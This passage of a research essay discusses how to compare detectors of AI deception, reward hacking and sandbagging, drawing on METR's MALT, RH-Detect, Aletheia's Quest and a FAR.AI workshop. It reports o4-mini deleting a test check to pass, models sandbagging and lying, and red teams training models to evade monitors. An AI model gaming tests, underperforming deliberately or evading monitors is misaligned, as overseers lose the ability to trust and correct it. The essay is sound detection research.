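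Claude often mentioned these instructions in its reasoning, which would have revealed the label. METR therefore had another model change phrases such as "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". It edited all the reasoning in the dataset the same way, so that the editing itself wouldn't distinguish the prompted runs. The intention is still explicit in the edited reasoning, and METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious.

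The best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 on reward hacking and 0.91 on sandbagging. At a false positive rate of 5%, they caught 87% of reward hacking cases and 78% of sandbagging cases. The natural and prompted cases are different behaviours, so these results don't show that natural misbehaviour is easier to detect. METR had little success in prompting models to hack rewards, and found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging.

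The difference in behaviour could also change which monitor performs best. Hiding the agent's reasoning from monitors had little effect on their scores for reward hacking but lowered their scores for sandbagging. METR suspects this is because a hack has to appear in the agent's code, whereas some sandbagging appears only in its reasoning. If so, a monitor that reads the reasoning would have an advantage on the prompted half of MALT because of the type of misbehaviour there, rather than because it was prompted.

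MALT also shows how much work it takes to label the harmless cases. METR had people check 1,014 harmless runs and estimates that 6% of the 8,229 unchecked ones have the wrong label. That would be about 490 runs, almost five times the number of natural reward hacks. A perfect monitor would flag all of them, and each flag would be counted as a false alarm. METR therefore reports its results only on the checked runs.

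### Do rankings agree on real reward hacking?

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tests six language models as reward hacking monitors on six datasets, including part of MALT. It records whether each dataset's hacks were prompted, but doesn't compare the monitors' rankings between prompted and unprompted hacks. Two of its categories allow a rough comparison. All the cases of reward tampering come from Countdown-Code, where OpenAI's o4-mini had to solve arithmetic puzzles and sometimes removed a check from the test file without being told to. All the cases of style gaming, such as padding a text with words that the scoring rewards, come from datasets with prompted hacks. The table gives the accuracy of the five monitors that completed every dataset.

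| Monitor | Unprompted reward tampering | Prompted style gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.4% | 91.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 99.1% | 95.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 98.2% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 57.8% | 66.2% |

GPT-5 Nano comes last in both columns. The other four can't be ranked on the unprompted hacks, because the best and worst of them differ by only about five of 334 transcripts. These hacks are natural in that nobody asked for them, but scores on them are close to the maximum, probably because the monitor can read the altered test file.

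The ranking changes much more on MALT and TRACE, the two datasets of long tool-using runs. GPT-5 Nano, which is last on the other datasets, comes first by accuracy (83.0%, against 82.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) and third by AUROC. But TRACE contains only prompted hacks and MALT mixes prompted and natural misbehaviour, so the change can't be attributed to natural misbehaviour. Quan and colleagues point out that length, tool format, type of hack and several other features change along with the source.

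Results can also differ between prompted datasets. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model to detect hacks and tested it on datasets left out of its training. The fine-tuned model beat the original on three of the four prompted datasets, but on the fourth, its AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.73. It also beat the original on Countdown-Code and MALT.

No published comparison yet seems to rank the same methods on both natural and prompted examples of the same behaviour. Quan and colleagues have since added material for a closer comparison: CheatBench, with about 840 unprompted cases of cheating by agents, and Terminal Wrench, with about 3,600 hacks by agents that had mostly been told to attack the task. Running the monitors on both would provide enough cases to compare the rankings, although the tasks and agents would still differ.

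## How should a researcher choose the settings for a comparison?

A researcher has to make most of the important choices in any comparison before testing the methods. Suppose a public agency uses a language model to compare bids from suppliers, and worries that the model secretly favours one firm, Northway. The agency could screen the model's recommendations with a chain-of-thought judge, a probe or a set of follow-up questions, and it asks a researcher to compare the three.

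### Start from the decision

The researcher first writes down what the agency will do with the result. The model makes 2,000 recommendations a week and the staff have time for about 20 false alarms, so a detector may flag at most 1% of the fair recommendations. The agency would pay for a probe only if it caught at least ten percentage points more of the biased recommendations than the judge did. The researcher therefore needs many fair recommendations to set a threshold that meets the 1% limit, and her test must be able to detect a difference of ten points.

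The decision also determines what she has to show about the test model. As Cooney and colleagues point out, if a detector will be one auditing tool among several, it may be enough to show that the test model does the harmful thing. If the detector has to support claims about what a model believes, its testers must show that the test model believes the opposite of what it says. The agency wants to catch biased recommendations whatever the model believes, so the researcher only has to show that the test model's recommendations are biased.

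### Verify the behaviour with separate evidence

The researcher needs evidence of the bias that none of the three methods uses. She writes invented bids, asks the model for a recommendation, then swaps the firms' names and asks again. If the model recommends the same firm after the swap, it favours that firm. None of the three methods is given the second answer. The agency can't rely on this test for real bids, because a real firm's name is linked to relevant facts, such as a record of late deliveries. If she had confirmed the bias from the model's written reasoning instead, she would have given an advantage to the judge, which uses that reasoning.

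The fair recommendations come from a copy of the model that she trained in the same way, but on even-handed examples. She makes sure Northway wins equally often in both groups, because otherwise a method could score well just by checking which firm won.

### Pilot cheap baselines and a privileged reference

Before building a large test, a researcher tries some simple baselines on a few dozen cases to see how much room they leave for improvement. Hopkins and colleagues chose their models this way. On Gemma 3, prompted baselines had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.80, which left room for fine-tuning to help. On the much larger Qwen3-235B, prompting alone reached 0.98 to 0.99, which is partly why the fine-tuning experiments were inconclusive. Models also did better when asked whether the AI in a transcript had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" A poorly worded prompt can therefore make a setting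 seem to have more room for improvement than it does.

A researcher shouldn't reuse the pilot scores in the final comparison. Suppose a baseline is right 80% of the time in each of ten candidate settings, and she pilots it on 50 cases in each. Its lowest pilot score will be about 71% on average. If she picks that setting and compares the pilot score with an equally good new method's score on fresh cases, the new method will seem about nine points better. Running the baseline again on the fresh cases removes this error, but it doesn't correct for choosing settings where the baseline really is weak. Choosing such settings is reasonable for testing whether fine-tuning can improve on prompting, but not for testing which is better overall.

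If every baseline scores near chance, she needs a privileged reference, a method that has information the compared methods lack. That information could be a description of the hidden behaviour or labelled examples from the same model. In the example, the privileged reference is the ordinary judge with an added note explaining how the model favours Northway. It reads the same text as the judge without the note, so its score shows whether the text contains evidence that a reader can find when they know what to look for.

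The note must not give away the labels. If the model favoured Northway only in contracts worth more than a million pounds, and the note included this fact, the reference could sort the cases by price without finding any bias in them.

Notus, one of the validation sets in Aletheia's Quest, shows why baselines aren't enough. The organisers' methods had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.71 on it, and anyone who saw only those scores might have suspected that the labels were faulty. EleutherAI's black-box method then did much better. A privileged reference could have shown before the contest that the setting was hard but solvable.

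### Change one source of difficulty at a time

The researcher then builds a series of settings. In setting A, a system prompt tells the model to favour Northway and deny doing so. In setting B, she trains the model to do the same thing, with the same bids and firm. In setting C, she also trains the model to favour Northway, but more subtly. It never praises the firm and only dwells on small but real risks in its rivals' bids.

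Suppose a researcher tests detection methods in three settings. In A, a model is instructed to favour Northway. In B, a model is trained to favour it, and in C, a model is trained to favour it more subtly. If a method works in A and fails in B, the change from instruction to training is the likely cause. If she skipped B and the method failed in C, she couldn't tell whether the training or the subtler bias was responsible. The trained models also need to show the bias about equally often, because a model that rarely favours Northway may be harder to catch for that reason alone.

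A researcher can easily change two things at once by accident. This happened in EleutherAI's earlier work on a related problem, detecting when a model switches to an unusual way of answering. The researchers trained Mistral 7B to answer accurately when a prompt named Alice and to follow an unreliable rule when it named Bob. Because the name changed along with the way of answering, a detector could succeed by recognising the two names. The researchers therefore replaced each name with a set of names and used some of them only in the test, which made the task harder on some datasets.

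They also developed the detectors on easy questions and tested them on hard ones. In a dataset of science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 95% of the easy questions and "false" for over 95% of the hard ones. A detector that failed on this dataset might have been confused by the difficulty or by the reversal of the answers.

### Fix access, tuning and the false positive rate

Next, the researcher decides what each method may read, how much compute it may use and how much effort to spend tuning it. She should try as many prompts for the judge as layers for the probe. Cooney and colleagues tuned their detectors on 3,000 examples with different trivia questions and system prompts from those in the test.

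A detector's access includes any unlabelled test cases it can use. In the Alice and Bob experiments, some detectors could use only trusted examples, while others could also analyse the whole unlabelled test set. The best average AUROC was 0.87 for the first group and 0.94 for the second. An auditor with a large archive of transcripts could use detectors from the second group, but a monitor that has to react to each output as it appears could not.

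She should also choose the metric and the false positive rate before seeing any results. In Aletheia's Quest, the organisers ranked teams by balanced accuracy for three weeks and then switched to AUROC. The choice made a large difference on Iris, the easier of the two validation sets. EleutherAI's black-box method beat the organisers' judge by 8 points in balanced accuracy, but by only half a point in AUROC. For the Qwen models, the metrics even disagreed about which of the organisers' own methods was better:

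| Method on Iris with Qwen | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge | 0.964 | 0.828 |
| Organisers' follow-up probe | 0.989 | 0.818 |

The difference in balanced accuracy is small enough to be due to chance. But a researcher who looked at both columns before choosing a metric could pick the one that favoured the method she preferred. The agency's researcher can't do this, because the limit was already set at 1% based on the staff's workload.

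### Hold out whole behaviours and models

Testing on new transcripts from a familiar model mainly shows whether a method has memorised its training examples. Researchers have to hold out entire behaviours from training to find out whether the method works on behaviour its developers didn't anticipate. Hopkins and colleagues' fine-tuned detectors looked excellent until tested on types of lie that were missing from their training.

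EleutherAI ran five of its linear probes on its wider collection of datasets. Each probe did very well on some datasets, but on at least one it gave lies significantly lower suspicion scores than honest answers. Testing on new transcripts from the familiar datasets would not have revealed this.

*AuditBench* used six of its 14 behaviours to tune its tools, but its headline averages cover all 14. Anyone who tests a new tool on the benchmark could report results separately for the other eight behaviours, which cover 32 models that were not used in the original tuning.

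Behaviours and models are also the units to count when working out how certain a result is. Suppose the probe's lead over the judge varies from model to model with a standard deviation τ of 10 percentage points. With k models and m biased recommendations from each, the standard error of the average lead is

√( τ² / k + σ² / (k × m) ),

where σ² is the variance of the difference between the methods on a single recommendation. If they disagree on a quarter of the recommendations, σ² is about 0.25.

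| Models | Recommendations from each | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250 | 5.2 points |
| 4 | 2,500 | 5.0 points |
| 40 | 25 | 2.2 points |

Collecting ten times as many recommendations from the same four models would hardly reduce the standard error, whereas spreading the original 1,000 over 40 models would more than halve it. If the researcher treated the 1,000 recommendations from four models as independent, she would calculate a standard error of only 1.6 points and might report a five-point lead as a clear win. With four models, a lead would need to be about 17 points to be significant at the 5% level.

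The number of models that count as separate depends on the claim. *AuditBench* has 56 models, but they provide only 14 cases for a claim about untested behaviours and only one for a claim about models other than Llama 3.3 70B, since the main results all come from that base model. Sheshadri and colleagues have released versions built on Qwen 3 14B, so other researchers can check whether the results hold on another base model. The agency uses only one model, so its researcher gains more by training several copies that favour different firms in different ways than by repeating one bias on many base models.

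### What the results allow her to conclude

Suppose the researcher sets every threshold to flag 1% of fair recommendations and gets the following balanced accuracies, which are also invented. The last column shows the privileged reference. She built two versions of setting C from separate training runs.

| Setting | Judge | Probe | Follow-up questions | Judge with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
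| A | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| C, version 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| C, version 2 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Setting A shows that all three methods run properly and can catch a model that obeys an instruction to cheat. If the agency worried only about such instructions, it could buy the cheapest method. The scores can't be used to rank the methods, because the probe catches 99% of the biased recommendations and the follow-up questions catch 95%, a smaller difference than the agency said it cared about.

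Setting B supports a ranking. At the agreed limit on false alarms, the probe catches 71% of the biased recommendations, the judge 45% and the follow-up questions 11%. The probe leads the judge by 26 points, well over the ten the agency asked for. If this lead holds across several separately trained models, the agency has a good reason to prefer the probe for detecting biases of this kind.

In the first version of setting C, none of the three methods is good enough. Scores near 0.50 at a strict threshold can hide moderate separation, so she also checks the AUROCs. Suppose these are near 0.5 too. The judge with the note catches 81% of the biased recommendations, which shows that the bias has left evidence in the text for better methods to find, although perhaps none will reach 0.90 without the note. If the agency already suspects a particular firm and knows how the model might help that firm,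 the agency could write such a note itself, which would make the reference a practical way to check that one suspicion.

The second version doesn't yet support any conclusion about the methods. The note may describe the bias wrongly, the text may contain no trace of it, or the training may have failed. The researcher should repeat the name swap on all the recommendations from this version. If the model's choices don't change with the name, she should withdraw the version and say why.

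If the choices do follow the name, the model is biased and the methods have missed it. The researcher can then try a reference method with different access, such as a probe trained on the model's activations using its labelled recommendations. If the probe succeeds on new bids, the activations contain a signal that the text apparently lacks. If it also fails, she can report that the bias exists and that none of the methods she tried detected it, but not that it is undetectable.

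### Report every method on every setting

An average would hide most of these findings. Over the four rows, the probe averages 0.71 and the judge 0.68, so the 13-point difference in setting B shrinks to less than 4 points. Someone who saw only the averages might think the methods were almost equally good everywhere.

Leaving out inconvenient settings is worse, because it can create a difference where none exists. Suppose two methods are equally good on average, but the lead of one over the other varies between settings with a standard deviation of 10 points. If a researcher tests both in eight settings and drops the two where her favourite does worst against the other, it will seem to lead by about 4 points on average. She may have a plausible excuse for each omission, since any setting has some flaw she could point to afterwards.

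A researcher can exclude a setting where the behaviour is missing, as long as she bases the decision on evidence about the model and not on the detectors' scores. EleutherAI excluded two of the twelve datasets in the Alice and Bob experiments because the models had not learned to answer differently enough for the two sets of names. An exclusion rule is most convincing when the researcher writes it down in advance and applies it to every setting, including those where the detector she favours does well.

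The settings where a method fails also show when not to rely on it. After finding its probes unreliable in unfamiliar settings, EleutherAI kept only one probe in its final white-box entry. It used this probe only when a transcript included tool use and the judge had found no factual claims to check.

### What the FAR.AI workshop agreed on

In February 2026, FAR.AI brought together about 25 researchers from AI companies, government institutes, universities and independent organisations to discuss deception detection. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports that they debated 15 principles for evaluating methods and agreed on five requirements. Researchers should explain how they know whether the model is lying, exactly what their method is supposed to detect, and what kinds of input they tested it on. They should also examine whether it works on data unlike its training data,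 and state what would have to change in the world for it to stop working.

The last of these requirements received 16 of 17 votes. One group feared that a method that depends on, for example, readable reasoning could become "safety washing" if people used it on models that don't provide any. Of 15 voters, 12 wanted a requirement for transfer to new data, and one group suggested that anyone who trains a detector should study at least two kinds of data.

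These requirements mostly cover what researchers should document. A paper could meet all five and still compare its methods only in settings where every method succeeds. The participants were also divided over whether researchers must state the intended balance between false alarms and misses. Seven thought it essential, five thought it desirable, and two thought it neither. One participant would require it only for deployed methods. The case for requiring it is stronger in a comparison, because the balance can decide which method wins.

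A smaller group proposed around 30 test settings and voted on which would do most to build trust in a detection method. Its favourite was a contest in which a red team trains a model to carry out a secret deceptive task without alerting a blue team's monitor, while the blue team may question the model. It also rated three other ideas highly:

- asking a model about its motives after it has done something suspicious, and running the detector on its answers
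- games that reward bluffing
- debates in which a suspect model tries to persuade a judge, to see whether a detector helps the judge reach the right conclusion

The group gave low ratings to transcripts of models that lie on instruction and to datasets of sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. It considered them too easy or too unlike realistic deception. The group was small and met at an event whose host argues for white-box methods, and it didn't test whether its favourite settings give a better ranking of methods.

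### Realistic cases or clear labels?

The participants wanted both realistic deception and a firm basis for the labels, but these often conflict. In the data from Hopkins and colleagues, models lied readily in staged debates, where the system prompt told them to. Such lies are easy to label, but any monitor that can read the prompt can trivially catch them. When the researchers had GPT-5 check all their labels with full information about each case, about a quarter changed. In the cases that tested whether a model judges a message differently when it appears to be the model's own, 46% of the labels were unstable. Nobody had told the models to lie in those cases, and it is debatable whether they lied at all.

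Smith and colleagues prioritise reliable labels. Those who prioritise realism can reply that a test using models that were told to lie may rank the methods by how well they detect obedience, even if every label is correct. More data fixes neither labelling errors nor a lack of realism. Researchers can reduce labelling errors by checking a small number of realistic cases very carefully, but checking an instructed lie doesn't make it realistic. For a decision about deployment, a few hundred well-checked realistic cases from many models are therefore more useful than thousands of instructed lies. For daily work on a probe, instructed lies are easier to produce and usually good enough.

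Some settings the workshop group favoured partly avoid the conflict. In a secret-task contest, the red team knows which task it trained the model to do, so the blue team's answer can be marked without determining what the model believes. In a debate, the organisers only need to know the right answer to the question.

### One shared benchmark or settings built for the purpose?

When everyone uses the same benchmark, readers can compare results from different papers, and nobody can choose a test that suits their own method. But a shared benchmark can quickly leave little room for improvement. EleutherAI had a mean AUROC of 0.985 on Iris by the second week of the contest. Teams could also submit a new detector every half hour, so the validation sets gradually became tuning data.

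A setting built for one decision can match the model, the behaviour and the limit on false alarms that matter for that decision. An agency that wants to test for biased procurement advice, for example, won't find a public benchmark for it. But a researcher who builds both the method and the test can easily fit one to the other without meaning to.

Aletheia's Quest combined the two approaches by keeping a common ranking but commissioning new datasets for it. Cadenza Labs' call for proposals, *Red Team*, said each team could receive $25,000 and up to $2,000 in computing costs, and had to keep its data private until the contest ended. If all nine teams received the full amount, the datasets cost $243,000, far more than most research groups could spend on a comparison.

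The call asked for lies that are hard for current methods to detect, and applicants had to explain why they expected theirs to be hard. Such lies leave room for better methods to score higher. But if a team tested lies on existing detectors and kept only those the detectors missed, the ranking would be biased against those detectors and similar ones. Teams can avoid this by stating what should make their lies hard to detect, such as their reliance on a belief that only the suspect model holds, and keeping all the lies they produce that way.

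A researcher with a modest budget could test her methods on one public benchmark as well as in her own settings. If her probe outperforms the judge in her own settings but does worse on the benchmark, readers will at least know that the result depends on the setting.

### Must every method face models trained to beat it?

FAR.AI proposed that researchers should document how a method performs under optimisation pressure, for instance when developers train a model against the detector and the model may learn to evade it. Of the 16 people who voted on this principle, nine would drop it, five thought it desirable and two would require it. Several argued that measuring this is a major research question of its own, and too much to expect of a typical paper on lie detection. One proposed that authors should only have to say whether they claim a method is safe to train against.

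Others want much more adversarial testing. A discussion group at the same workshop recommended training models to fool monitors, and reporting which attacks a monitor withstands instead of a pass or fail. Cooney and colleagues consider it an important next step to train model organisms against detectors, because their own tests don't match the pressure that a frontier model's training might exert.

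These positions are compatible if the requirement depends on the claim being made. A new probe may be worth publishing before anyone has tried to evade it, and a compulsory red team would mostly exclude researchers who lack the resources for one. But a developer who trains a model on a detector's score is pushing the model to evade the detector, so untested robustness is a serious gap. The workshop's participants also thought that a safety claim about a deployed model should meet a higher standard than a paper exploring a new technique.

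If a red team trains a model to evade a probe and then tests both the probe and a judge on it, the comparison favours the judge. To make the comparison fair, the researcher should have the red team train a separate model against each method, with the same budget, and run every method on all of the models. She can then see how much each method's performance drops when it is the target, and whether a model trained to evade one method also evades the others.
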